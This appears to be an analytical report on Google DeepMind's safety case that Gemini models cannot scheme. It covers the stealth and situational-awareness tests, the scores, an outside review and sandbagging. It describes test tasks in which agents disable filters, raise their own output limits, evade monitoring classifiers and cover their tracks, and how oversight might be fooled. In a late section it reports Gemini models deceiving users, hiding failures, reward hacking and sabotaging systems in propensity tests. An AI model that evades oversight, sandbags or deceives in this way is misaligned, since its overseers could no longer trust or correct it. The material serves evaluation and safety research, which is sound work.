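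A scheming model might behave well in tests because it recognizes them, or because it judges that an apparent opportunity isn't worth the risk of getting caught. It might also misbehave very rarely. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a model that acts on only one good opportunity in 10,000. A developer who offered it 1,000 such opportunities in testing would have about a 10% chance of seeing it misbehave even once. Over a million opportunities in real use, it would misbehave about 100 times.

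Google avoids the problem by assuming the worst about the model's goals. In effect, it sets the middle factor to 1 and argues that the model would still lack the ability to do severe harm, so a mistake about its goals can't undermine the conclusion. This approach also fits the wider strategy in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, whose second line of defense uses monitoring and access control to limit harm from a misaligned model.

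Because the safety case already assumes a hostile model, evidence of hostility can't directly weaken it, and evidence of good behavior can't support it. If Google has underestimated the model's abilities, the safety case therefore gives no other reason to think the model is safe.

The argument still depends partly on the model's goals. Google infers that a model lacks a capability when it fails tests for it, but this inference holds only if the model tried to pass. A misaligned model might have a reason not to try. Assuming misalignment therefore makes the conclusion more cautious but also casts doubt on the test results behind it.

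The argument will also hold only for a limited time. Developers want agents that understand their surroundings and plan well, and situational awareness and stealth depend on largely the same skills. The July 2025 post calls the inability case "an effective early-game strategy" but predicts that future models will become too capable for it. It describes a plan to rely next on monitoring the chain of thought.

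Google has since begun to study the factor it left out, a model's propensity to scheme. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and Ho, 2026) gave Gemini models chances to scheme while they worked on coding tasks in Google's own alignment research codebases. The models did not scheme unprompted in a realistic internal setting, but they sometimes did when a prompt encouraged agency or gave them a hidden goal.

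## How the two abilities are tested and what Gemini models scored

Google's evidence that Gemini models lack stealth and situational awareness comes mainly from 16 tests that Phuong and colleagues introduced in 2025. Eleven measure situational awareness and five measure stealth. In each test, the model works as an agent, receiving a task in a simulated environment and acting through tools such as commands that read or edit files. Phuong and colleagues released the tests openly, so other researchers can run them.

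### The situational awareness challenges

In a typical situational awareness challenge, the agent has an ordinary goal, but something in its own setup stands in the way. The agent has to work out what the obstacle is and that it can remove it. For example, it might need to write an angry email while a filter blocks swear words, so it has to find the filter and turn it off. Factual knowledge about language models isn't enough, because a model might have learned that agents often run with filters and still fail to infer that one is blocking its own email.

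Google discusses seven of the eleven challenges by name in its reports on Gemini models. They can be grouped by the part of the setup that the agent has to understand:

- *Limits on its processing.* In Max Tokens, a setting restricts how much text the agent can write at a time. Context Size Mod, going by its name, concerns how much text the agent can take into account.
- *Tools and permissions.* In Disabled Tool, the agent has to change its configuration to give itself access to more tools. In Faulty Tool, it has a calculator that gives strange answers and could try to repair it. Approved Directories appears to concern the folders that the agent may use.
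- *Records and supervision.* Read Logs and Oversight Frequency appear to concern the records that a system keeps and how often someone checks the agent's work.

Most of these actions would be harmless in themselves, and a user might be glad if an agent repaired its own calculator. Google tests for them because sabotage would take the same skill. Knowledge about supervision would probably help a saboteur more than knowledge about output limits, but Google's totals weight every challenge equally. A score of three out of eleven also doesn't show which parts of its situation a model understands.

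### Max Tokens step by step

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Max Tokens, the agent's configuration file severely limits how many tokens it can write at a time, and the agent receives a task that needs a longer output. To succeed, it has to go through roughly these steps:

1. It starts the task and runs into the limit.
2. It notices that its output is too short and works out that the cause is a restriction on itself, and not, say, a fault in the task.
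3. It infers that the restriction is a setting and finds the file that contains it.
4. It realizes that it can edit this file, and raises the limit. Its commands are output too, so they presumably have to fit within the old limit.
5. It writes the long output that the task requires.

Steps 2 and 3 make this a test of situational awareness, since editing a file is routine for a coding agent. In an easier version, the prompt tells the agent to edit the configuration file, which leaves little for the agent to discover. Google DeepMind excludes this version from its reported scores.

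### The stealth challenges

The five stealth challenges require the agent to achieve a devious objective unnoticed. They are Strategic Rule Breaking, Oversight Pattern, Cover Your Tracks, Classifier Evasion and Decision Sabotage.

Google describes Strategic Rule Breaking in the most detail. The agent works in customer support and has to resolve as many tickets as possible. Company rules prescribe the steps for each type of ticket, and the agent can work faster by breaking the rules. A separate system occasionally checks the work and penalizes any violations it finds.

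Suppose an agent that follows every rule resolves 20 tickets and scores 20. Another agent breaks the rules every time and resolves 40, but loses 25 points in penalties and scores 15. Willingness to cheat is therefore not enough to score well above 20. An agent also has to understand how the checks work and judge when a violation is worth the risk, which is the ability Google wants to measure.

In Classifier Evasion, the agent has a set of ordinary tasks and a secret goal. An automated system logs outputs that look suspicious, and the agent has to stop if the system logs more than two. The challenge measures whether the agent can make progress on the secret goal while producing very few suspicious outputs.

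The names of the other three suggest roughly what they measure. Oversight Pattern seems to test whether an agent can recognize patterns in how others supervise it, and Cover Your Tracks seems to test whether it can avoid leaving evidence of what it has done. Decision Sabotage has the same name that Google's safety case gives to the threat of slanted advice.

### How Google runs the tests

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, Google puts it in a scaffold, a program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. Before each action, Google's scaffold for Gemini 3 Pro made the model summarize what it had just observed, then check its strategy, then choose a single command. If the program couldn't read the command, it returned an error message and let the model try again, up to five times.

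The retries keep formatting errors from counting as a lack of ability. The structured reasoning is meant to help the model plan and make better use of what it has already seen. Each score therefore reflects both the model and its scaffold, and the same model might do better with a different scaffold.

Google gives a model 50 attempts at each stealth and situational awareness challenge. A model's output varies from run to run, so a single success or failure could be luck. Even 50 attempts leave much uncertainty. A model that succeeds 21 times has a measured success rate of 42%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 56%. A gap of ten percentage points between two models could easily be chance. If a model never succeeds, its true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

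Google reports the same number of attempts at these challenges for every model except Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, for which it gives no number. The other models' results are therefore easier to compare than those in cybersecurity, where Google gave newer models more attempts and better tools and warned that the results were not strictly comparable.

Google doesn't always test the exact model it releases. It ran these tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and expected the final version to perform similarly, because general capability evaluations had shown no material change. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it tested a preview from March 2025 and applied the conclusion to versions up to June. For Deep Think, it tested a preliminary implementation that differed slightly from the released one in its prompt and its handling of long outputs.

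Researchers also spot-checked transcripts, partly with Gemini's help, for failures caused by the test itself, since these could make a capable model look incapable. For Gemini 3 Pro, an automated analysis looked for 12 kinds of problem, including error messages from the test environment.

### When a challenge counts as solved

For most models it tests, Google reports how many challenges the model solved and plots a normalized score for each challenge. A normalized score is a result rescaled against a reference point, which for the stealth challenges is the human score. If people succeeded in 40% of their attempts at a challenge and a model succeeded in 30%, the model's normalized score would be 0.75.

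Raw success rates would be hard to interpret without the human comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in only about 35% of its attempts at Oversight Pattern, but people did about as well.

Google also normalizes the situational awareness scores, but does not explain in its model reports what the reference point is. It is more open about RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that it uses to assess machine learning ability. There the formula is:

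normalized score = (*y* − *s*) / (*r* − *s*)

Here *y* is the model's score, *s* is the score of a valid but poor solution that the model receives as a starting point, and *r* is the score of a good solution written by a person. A result of 0 means the model has not improved on the starting point, and 1 means it has matched the person's score.

In cybersecurity, Google counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds in at least one attempt. Google does not state the rule for situational awareness in its model reports, but the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show that it is stricter. The model had no successes on eight of the eleven challenges, so it succeeded at least once on each of the other three, but Google counted only two as solved. The success rate required can't be higher than 42%, because that was the model's best on any challenge.

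The pass mark for stealth seems to be close to the human score. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the model matched human performance on Strategic Rule Breaking and passed. It approached human performance on Cover Your Tracks but did not pass.

Google does not state in its model reports how many people took the tests or how skilled they were, so it is unclear how this human score relates to the safety case's bar for stealth, the 95th percentile of human ability. If they were typical office workers, a model could solve all five challenges and still be far below that bar. If they were experts in evading oversight, solving even one challenge would be more worrying.

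### Scores for Gemini 2.5 and the Gemini 3 series

The table gives the results Google has published in its reports and model cards. Google judged all the tested models below the threshold for stealth and situational awareness, and considered the untested ones unlikely to reach any critical level.

| Model | Published | Situational awareness | Stealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 2 of 11 | 2 of 5 |
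| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | 3 of 11 | 1 of 4, plus one that Google assumed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 3 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Deep Think mode) | February 2026 | Almost 100% success on three challenges, no total given | Similar to Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Not tested, relies on Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not tested, relies on Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Not tested, relies on Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not tested, relies on Gemini 3.1 Pro |
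| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Stronger than Gemini 3.1 Pro, no total given | Similar to Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Not tested, relies on Gemini 3.7 Flash | Not tested, relies on Gemini 3.7 Flash |

Phuong and colleagues ran the tests on several frontier models and found that none showed concerning levels of either ability. Their safety case covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose best situational awareness result was the 42% success rate on Disabled Tool. Google found that the model often failed to think through its situation and find a credible strategy, and that it sometimes had trouble with long plans. Such a model would probably get stuck at step 2 or 3 of Max Tokens.

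Gemini 2.5 Pro was better at stealth. It succeeded in about 44% of attempts at Decision Sabotage and 35% at Oversight Pattern, but had low success rates on the other three challenges. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the results only weakly support the claim that the model lacks these abilities in real deployments.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which tests several hypotheses in parallel before it answers, solved one more situational awareness challenge than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It did reasonably well on Disabled Tool, Read Logs and Approved Directories but made little progress on most of the other challenges. Google DeepMind considered this performance comparable to that of earlier models.

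### Why five stealth challenges became four

In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google refers to five stealth evaluations when describing its threat modeling but four when describing its methods. It reports the model's result as one out of four and does not explain why the two counts differ.

The explanation is in the Deep Think model card from three months earlier. Google had left out one stealth challenge that previous models could solve, and assumed that Deep Think would solve it too. Google does not name the challenge, but the other four appear in the Gemini 3 Pro report, so the missing one was probably Decision Sabotage, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro had its highest stealth score.

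Because of this change, someone comparing the totals could easily think that stealth had declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of five challenges (40%), while Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro each solved one of four (25%). If both newer models would also have solved the missing challenge, all three would score two out of five.

The models did not all solve the same challenges. Gemini 2.5 Pro apparently solved Decision Sabotage and Oversight Pattern, whereas Deep Think solved Strategic Rule Breaking. Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than the Gemini 2.5 models on Oversight Pattern. A newer model can evidently fail a challenge that an older one could solve, so it isn't certain that Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro would have solved the challenge Google left out. If they would have failed it, Google has overestimated Deep Think's stealth, which is safer than underestimating it.

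### Gemini 3 Pro

Gemini 3 Pro solved as many situational awareness challenges as Deep Think had. It made notable gains on Read Logs and Approved Directories, but Google DeepMind found that it "does not consistently improve on Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores" and that many of its scores were lower.

This is surprising because Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly twice as many of Google's hard cybersecurity challenges as its predecessors. That progress evidently did not carry over to these tests. Google concluded that the model still lacked the abilities it would need on both sets of challenges to reach the CCL.

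### Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think

Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on Max Tokens, Context Size Mod and Oversight Frequency. Google DeepMind noted that no other model had consistently solved any of the three. In Max Tokens, the model reliably recognized that a setting was limiting it and changed that setting.

Google doesn't give a total for Gemini 3.1 Pro and describes its performance on the other challenges only as inconsistent. If solving a challenge means succeeding consistently, Gemini 3 Pro had not solved these three. Gemini 3.1 Pro's total would then be six out of eleven if it could also solve every challenge that Gemini 3 Pro had, though earlier models could not always solve everything their predecessors had.

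Google tested the model in Deep Think mode and gives no stealth or situational awareness results without it, so some of the gain might come from the extra reasoning rather than the new model. In cybersecurity, however, where Google tested the model both ways, it performed considerably worse with Deep Think after accounting for the extra computation. Not knowing how much the extra reasoning contributed makes it harder to tell how fast the models themselves are improving. It matters less for judging whether the model is dangerous, since Google has to consider the most the model can do.

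Stealth performance stayed at about the level of Gemini 3 Pro. If Google could no longer rely on its models lacking situational awareness, its safety case would depend entirely on the stealth results, which come from only four challenges.

By the safety case's standard, a dangerous model needs only "basic" situational awareness. A model that can almost always find and change the setting that limits its output seems to have some awareness of this kind. Google has not specified how many challenges a model must solve to reach the basic level, so outsiders can't check its judgment that Gemini 3.1 Pro fell short.

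### The missing alert threshold

Google said Gemini 3.1 Pro had not reached the alert threshold for misalignment, but its model reports do not include a number for that threshold, so readers can't tell whether the model was one challenge short of it or far below it.

It is also unclear how the threshold works. Google might use the number of solved challenges or an average score, and it might set separate thresholds for stealth and situational awareness. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, Google attributes the result to the model's inconsistent performance on the remaining situational awareness challenges. If a model had to do well on both sets of challenges to trigger the alert, the weak stealth results alone might have prevented it. The explanation makes more sense if a high situational awareness score can trigger the alert by itself, but Google doesn't confirm this.

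For machine learning research, Google DeepMind's alert threshold is an average score on RE-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27, and Google DeepMind placed it below the threshold, so the threshold must be above 1.27. Readers can't work out a similar lower limit for misalignment, because the model card has no total or average score for it.

A published number would also let outsiders check that Google set the threshold before seeing the results. The Gemini 3 Pro report gives no alert threshold for misalignment either. After version 3.1 of the framework came out in April 2026, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page still listed only Gemini 3 Pro under full safety reports.

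### The later Flash models

The later models in the series were Flash models, which are priced lower than Google's Pro models, and Google did not run the stealth and situational awareness tests on all of them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) report that neither model had meaningful new capabilities in the framework's risk domains compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google therefore relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro's results and was confident that both Flash models were unlikely to reach any CCL.

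This is open to question for Gemini 3.6 Flash. It scored 49% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 12%. Google DeepMind acknowledged that the model "excels at agents and coding" but did not count this as a meaningful change under the framework. The situational awareness challenges are agent tasks that involve reading and editing files, so a large improvement in agent work might well affect the results. Gemini 3 Pro's results show that such an improvement does not necessarily do so, but Google could have found out by running the tests.

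Both Flash models came out after version 3.1 of the framework introduced the TCL for stealth and situational awareness, but their model cards give a conclusion only about CCLs. Google would probably have reached the same conclusion about the TCL, since the wording of the threshold had barely changed.

Google tested Gemini 3.7 Flash against the TCL. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the model was similar to Gemini 3.1 Pro in stealth and stronger in situational awareness. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost perfect scores on three challenges, so if Google used the same set, most of the improvement must have come from the other eight. Google found that the new model could tell when it was being tested but could not get around the test environment's restrictions. Google concluded that the model had not reached the TCL. The model card gives no scores for either ability and refers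 readers to a separate framework report.

Gemini 3.8 Flash followed a month later. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) bases its conclusion on the results for Gemini 3.7 Flash, again because the company found no meaningful new capabilities.

In these model cards, Google now assesses stealth by comparing each new model with an earlier one. It describes Gemini 3.7 Flash as similar to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it had described as similar to Gemini 3 Pro, the last of these models for which the cards and reports give a total. Even if each comparison is fair, stealth could increase slightly each time. These increases could add up to a substantial one, which readers could detect only if Google published the scores each time.

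## How far low scores show inability

Gemini models failed most of the stealth and situational awareness challenges, and Google concluded that they lacked both abilities. The framework's acceptance rule depends on the same kind of inference. A model below every threshold passes because, according to version 3.1, it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. But a model can also fail a test because of bad luck, poor tools or instructions from its testers, or differences between the task and the real situation, or it can fail on purpose.

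### What 50 failures show

Suppose a model fails a challenge in all 50 of the attempts that Google gives it. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of 50 failures is (1 − *p*)^50. The highest success rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is:

(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

Google could therefore be 95% confident that the true success rate is no higher than about 5.8%. Lowering this limit to 1% would take 299 failures in a row, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000.

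Whether a 5% success rate matters depends on what happens when the model fails. An agent that overlooks a useful setting usually loses nothing and may come across it again in its next task. At 5% per task, it would have a better than 99% chance of noticing the setting at least once in 100 tasks. An agent that fails to cover up its actions may get caught the first time, so a low success rate is more reassuring for stealth than for situational awareness.

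The 5.8% limit accounts only for chance, and it applies to one model, in one scaffold, on one task. If the scaffold makes the model fail in the same way every time, 5,000 attempts will produce 5,000 failures. The limit will shrink to 0.06%, but the model might still succeed in a better scaffold. Bringing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind says it seeks to test models with scaffolding and computing power similar to those in the systems people will probably build with them. It also warns that outsiders may put much more effort into elicitation than the company puts into assessing risk.

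The limit doesn't account for unrepresentative tasks either. Fifty failures at Max Tokens, where the agent has to find and raise the cap on its own output, show that the model would rarely succeed at that task, but not how often it would find a gap in a company's monitoring.

### The outside review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, examines this inference in the most detail. It reviews Google's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. Most of the reviewers belonged to the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, and the authors also included researchers from SaferAI and City St George's, University of London.

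The team used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety arguments that team member Robin Bloomfield had helped develop. Under this method, a safety case succeeds only if no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. To avoid influencing one another, the reviewers first read Google's paper separately and wrote down their doubts. They then modeled the deployed system, worked out how it could cause harm, checked each claim for flaws and weighed the evidence. Finally, they wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that Google had not justified its conclusion.

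The reviewers assessed Google's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro as if Google had used it to decide on deployment, although they couldn't tell whether it had or whether the paper was exploratory research. They also tried to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the bias of developers who assess their own work. Their findings therefore show where the argument can be challenged, but don't establish how likely the model was to cause harm. They praised Google for setting out its argument unusually clearly and for releasing its tests.

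Google DeepMind had a limited part in the review. Mary Phuong, the lead author of the safety case, clarified its main claim beforehand, and the company could comment on a draft. Google had anticipated several of the objections in its own paper and acknowledged that its human comparison scores were few and noisy. The reviewers objected that Google had neither estimated the risks involved nor explained why they were acceptable.

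### Four routes to severe harm

Google had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers took it to mean more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They then worked out four ways a model that Google used internally could cause such harm.

| Route | Example | Are stealth and situational awareness necessary? | Reviewers' view of plausibility |
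| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A misaligned model weakens safeguards, and a more capable successor exploits the gaps | It changes a code scanner so that it skips certain files | Situational awareness probably is, stealth generally isn't | Low to moderate, but rising |
| Staff rely on AI until they no longer understand their own systems | Agents write most new software with little review | No | High without strong oversight |
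| A misaligned model causes harm directly | It combines harmless-looking actions until it can disable safeguards | Partly, because its surroundings can supply some of both | Low to medium-high, depending on the harm |
| An employee creates unsafe conditions by mistake | A test environment has a privileged account and open internet access | No, but they help | Moderate |

The routes that start with overreliance or an employee's mistake don't require a scheming model. They count against Google's main claim that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but not against the paper's narrower argument about scheming. Google could answer this objection by narrowing its main claim.

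The other two routes are a bigger problem for the argument. On the route through weakened safeguards, the reviewers thought a model would not need much stealth because people could not reliably check so much AI-written code. Each change would still have to look harmless. That takes some stealth, but perhaps much less than the top human level that Google assumed. On the direct route, the model could get information about its deployment from prompts and stored memories, so it would have less to work out for itself. The scaffold could also help it break a harmful plan into steps that each looked innocent.

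The reviewers concluded that Google had tested only the language model, one of the eleven components they identified in the deployed system. The others included memory, permissions, monitors and the people who review the work. Their conclusion slightly understates Google's testing, which also used a scaffold and tools. But a test scaffold may differ from the one employees use, and most tests took place in a single session, so they could not measure what a model might learn over weeks of work.

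The team also looked for past cases of severe harm that required no special stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

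These cases show that a single bad change can get past ordinary controls. They are weaker evidence about sabotage because both were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. A saboteur whose change looked like an honest mistake might still get it through the same way.

### How strongly the results support the claim

For each of Google's claims, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They published no figures because they thought any would be too subjective, but invented figures illustrate the reasoning.

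Suppose that a model incapable of stealth fails the tests 95% of the time, and that a tester initially thinks the model is equally likely to be capable or incapable of stealth. If a capable model would fail only 10% of the time, a failure should make the tester about 90% sure that the model is incapable. If a capable model would fail 60% of the time, perhaps because the tasks are narrow or the scaffold is poor, a failure should make the tester only about 61% sure.

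Barrett and colleagues found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on Google's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. They reached the same conclusions about situational awareness.

The situational awareness tests overlap. In nine of the eleven, the model has to realize that it can't finish its task without changing a configuration file. The other two involve repairing a tool and reading logs. The reviewers therefore counted about three distinct tests. A model that understands its situation might still fail the tests because it gives up easily or uses tools badly.

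The three challenges that Gemini 3.1 Pro had newly mastered all appear to be configuration tasks, so it had clearly shown the kind of awareness that most of the tests measure. Its inconsistent results on the other challenges may reflect difficulties specific to those tasks, so they are weak evidence that it lacked basic situational awareness.

Of the five stealth challenges, the reviewers found only Cover Your Tracks and Classifier Evasion really informative. Cover Your Tracks requires the model to carry out a cover-up from spotting the opportunity to removing the traces, and Classifier Evasion requires it to evade an active monitor. A model could fail Strategic Rule Breaking just because it plans badly. Oversight Pattern and Decision Sabotage revealed little about stealth in particular, and the reviewers thought Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on them were, if anything, weak evidence against Google's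 claim. A total such as one out of four therefore means little unless readers know which challenge the model solved.

### The three counter-cases

The first objection is that Google's test results can't show that a model lacks the abilities. The tests are narrow, and a model could fail them deliberately. The reviewers also argued that the tests measure what a model does, not what it understands. A model that notices a setting and leaves it alone gets the same score as one that never notices it, and Google did not examine the model's internal workings to tell the two apart.

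The reviewers also compared Google's evidence with the standard for other dangerous systems, whose developers typically have to show that the probability of failure is around one in a billion. By the same arithmetic as for the 50 attempts, showing this by testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure. No AI developer could run that many, so the comparison is mainly an argument for other kinds of evidence.

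The second counter-case concerns Google's assumption that ordinary human oversight would catch any model without exceptional stealth. Google did not specify who reviews the work, how quickly they can step in or who can shut the model down. The reviewers added that people tend to trust automated systems too much and stop paying attention when they get too many alerts. In Google's Decision Sabotage tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. Models may also help write the software that later monitors them.

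A model that scores low on the tests could still have enough stealth to get past reviewers in a real company if those reviewers are less alert than the monitors in the tests.

The third counter-case is that tests of a finished model are not enough, however good they are. The reviewers wanted evidence that the tested version is the one in use, that no model has tampered with the testing software, that someone has the authority to stop a deployment, and that the staff responsible for safety are competent.

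Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a similar criticism of AI safety cases in general in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They come from safety assurance, the field that develops ways to justify confidence in systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants. They think AI developers tend to call a system safe because they "cannot find issues with the system upon deployment". An aircraft, by contrast, is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not because it doesn't crash in test flights. Engineers do test how it withstands bird strikes, for example, but such tests are only one part of their argument that it is safe.

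The comparison with aviation shows how heavily Google relies on its tests, but it has a limit. Engineers can calculate the load a wing will bear before they build it, whereas AI developers have no comparable way to predict from a training plan how stealthy a model will be. For now, safety arguments will therefore have to rely more on tests in AI than in aviation. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for frontier AI. But developers could still follow their advice to gather evidence throughout a model's life, for example by examining whether its training rewarded deception.

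### Signs that Gemini recognized the tests

A model could also score low by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming to appear less capable. To do this, it would first need some evaluation awareness, meaning recognition that it is being tested. Google DeepMind looked for both in Gemini 3 Pro. It ran automated checks for sandbagging in every risk domain. Staff also read a sample of transcripts from the misalignment and machine learning research domains. They found several in which the model clearly recognized that it was in an artificial environment, but none in which it sandbagged.

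In an easier version of Max Tokens, the model wrote that the instructions were "likely a test of my ability to modify my own environment". In Cover Your Tracks, it detected that an email had the wrong time, suggested that this might be a flaw in the simulation, and carried on. In Strategic Rule Breaking, it raised the possibility that the reviewer was a language model it could manipulate with hidden instructions.

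In Faulty Tool, the challenge with the broken calculator, Gemini 3 Pro noticed the problem and considered a repair. It reasoned that in environments like this one, a strange tool might be deliberate and a later check might depend on the tool's output. If the model acted on this reasoning, it failed a test of situational awareness partly because it was aware of its situation. The model was trying to do what it thought the task required, so this isn't sandbagging, but it shows how a capable model can get a low score without intending to mislead.

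In Classifier Evasion, the model used the word "sandbag" when the monitor had flagged two of its outputs and a third flag would end the run. It meant holding back to avoid being stopped, not hiding an ability from the testers. The model considered giving up its secret goal and finishing only its ordinary tasks, but decided to keep trying.

Google's checks would probably have caught a model that wrote down a plan to fail, but they could have missed one that made a plausible mistake without explaining it. They could also have missed rare sandbagging, because staff read only some of the transcripts. If a model sandbagged in 1% of its attempts, someone who read 100 randomly chosen transcripts would have about a 37% chance of seeing no examples.

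Google vouches for Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning only on tasks that require reasoning. A model probably has to reason to succeed at a complicated cover-up, but it can fail without reasoning much. Its written reasoning is therefore better evidence of how it succeeded than of why it failed.

Low scores also call for caution because sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, can be hard to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a blue team could not reliably identify them. Methods based only on the models' behavior failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, worked somewhat better, but the red team's training could make their results misleading too.

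The experiment shows that a failure to find sandbagging is weak evidence that there is none. But the red team had trained these models to underperform, so we can't conclude from it that Gemini or any other model would do so by itself.

The researchers recommended training a model on tasks like those in the test, so that it learns to do its best on them. The drawback for stealth is that Google would be training a model to evade oversight. It could use an isolated copy, but if the copy then did well, Google might not know whether the training had revealed an existing ability or created a new one.

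### Why sandbagging takes some of the same ability

To sandbag on its own initiative, a model has to recognize the test, understand that a high score could lead to restrictions, and fail without arousing suspicion. These steps require situational awareness and stealth, so a model that lacked both abilities could not sandbag, and its low scores would reflect real inability. This argument is reasonable for early models. If the abilities develop gradually, testers should also see partial successes before a model becomes good enough to hide them.

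This argument is circular as a defense of the test results, because Google would have to know that a model lacks the abilities before it could trust the scores meant to show this. Barrett and colleagues pointed out that even modest strategic awareness would give a model both the means and a reason to underperform.

Sandbagging also takes much less skill than the sabotage Google is worried about. Google set the threshold for dangerous stealth at the top human level, but most people could fail an exam on purpose without getting caught. A model might learn to sandbag while it was still well below that threshold. Google would be right at first that the model could not cause severe harm, but the model's scores might stay low as it improved and crossed the threshold.

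### When one ability rises

If Google is 90% sure that a model lacks situational awareness and 90% sure that it lacks stealth, and the two judgments are independent, its safety case has a 1% chance of failing. If higher test scores reduce Google's confidence that the model lacks situational awareness to 50%, the chance rises to 5%. Once the model clearly has situational awareness, the chance is 10%, and the safety case depends entirely on the model lacking stealth.

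Google DeepMind reported gains in situational awareness for Gemini 3.1 Pro without a matching gain in stealth. The argument for inability therefore depends more on the stealth tests, and the reviewers judged that only two of those provide much evidence.

Gains in situational awareness can also make the stealth results less reliable. A model that understands its surroundings better is more likely to recognize a stealth test and to work out that failing it deliberately could serve its goals. If this raised the chance that Google was wrong about stealth from 10% to 20%, the chance that the whole argument failed would double, even with stealth scores unchanged.

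The reviewers recommended that Google show that a model has neither ability, since either one might be enough for severe harm in some circumstances. By that standard, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on three situational awareness challenges would have been a problem for the safety case no matter how badly the model did at stealth.

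## Deceptive behavior observed in Gemini models

In propensity tests, which measure whether a model misbehaves when it has the chance, Gemini models have deceived users about their work, sabotaged systems, and engaged in reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task without doing it as intended. Of these behaviors, sabotage is closest to the undermining of human control described in Google's threshold.

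The same behavior can have different causes. A model might have a stable tendency toward it, be following instructions or playing a part that the prompt suggests, or have misunderstood its situation. In simulations with models from six companies, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic (2026) similarly distinguished harmful compliance, in which a model carries out a harmful request, from agentic misalignment, in which a model pursues motives of its own.

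### Strategic deception in Gemini 3 Pro

The outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro built settings in which the model could gain an advantage through deception, scheming or sabotage. In some, they measured whether it would deceive a user or developer about what it had done. In others, they simulated AI research inside a company and measured whether the model would sabotage the research when nobody was monitoring it. The testers chose their own methods and worked with an earlier version of the model, similar to the one Google released.

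The testers found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind doesn't name the testers, describe any scenario, or give a rate, a transcript or a comparison with other models. It also gives no separate result for the research sabotage tests, so readers can't tell whether the model behaved well in them.

Without a rate, it's hard to tell from "substantial" and "limited" how often the model would deceive people. Suppose the circumstances arise in one agent task out of 1,000, and the model then deceives half the time. Over a million tasks, it would deceive people about 500 times. If the circumstances arise in only one task out of 100,000, it would do so about five times. Google's experts reviewed the tests and thought that the behavior could occur in "rare situations that could come up in real agentic deployments", where it might affect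 users' experience, but Google does not say how rare these situations are.

The word "propensity" suggests that the tendency to deceive comes from the model itself. Readers would need to see the prompts to be sure, because a model told to reach its goal no matter what is partly following instructions when it lies, unlike a model that lies after a simple request to fix a bug.

### Concealed failures

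*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) documents a more mundane deception, in which an agent hides its failure from the user. The researchers wrote 200 tasks in fields such as economics, medicine and law, each with an obstacle. They broke or removed tools, supplied incomplete information, or asked for things the agent could only partly deliver, such as a file that wasn't available.

All 11 agents in the study, including one that ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, deceived the user instead of reporting the problem. They frequently guessed, simulated a result or switched to a different source of information without telling the user.

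Models from several companies behaved deceptively without being asked to, so this looks like a common tendency of AI agents rather than a peculiarity of Gemini. Such behavior doesn't require much planning. An agent that can't open a file and invents its contents may only be trying to submit something that looks complete. This is still a problem for a user who relies on the invented contents, but it falls short of working against human control.

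### The ability to sabotage AI research

Google's assessment of machine learning research includes another finding from outside testers. They examined whether a scheming model could cause a catastrophe by sabotaging research on its successors while carrying out that research autonomously. They measured ability, so their result doesn't indicate whether Gemini 3 Pro would attempt such sabotage.

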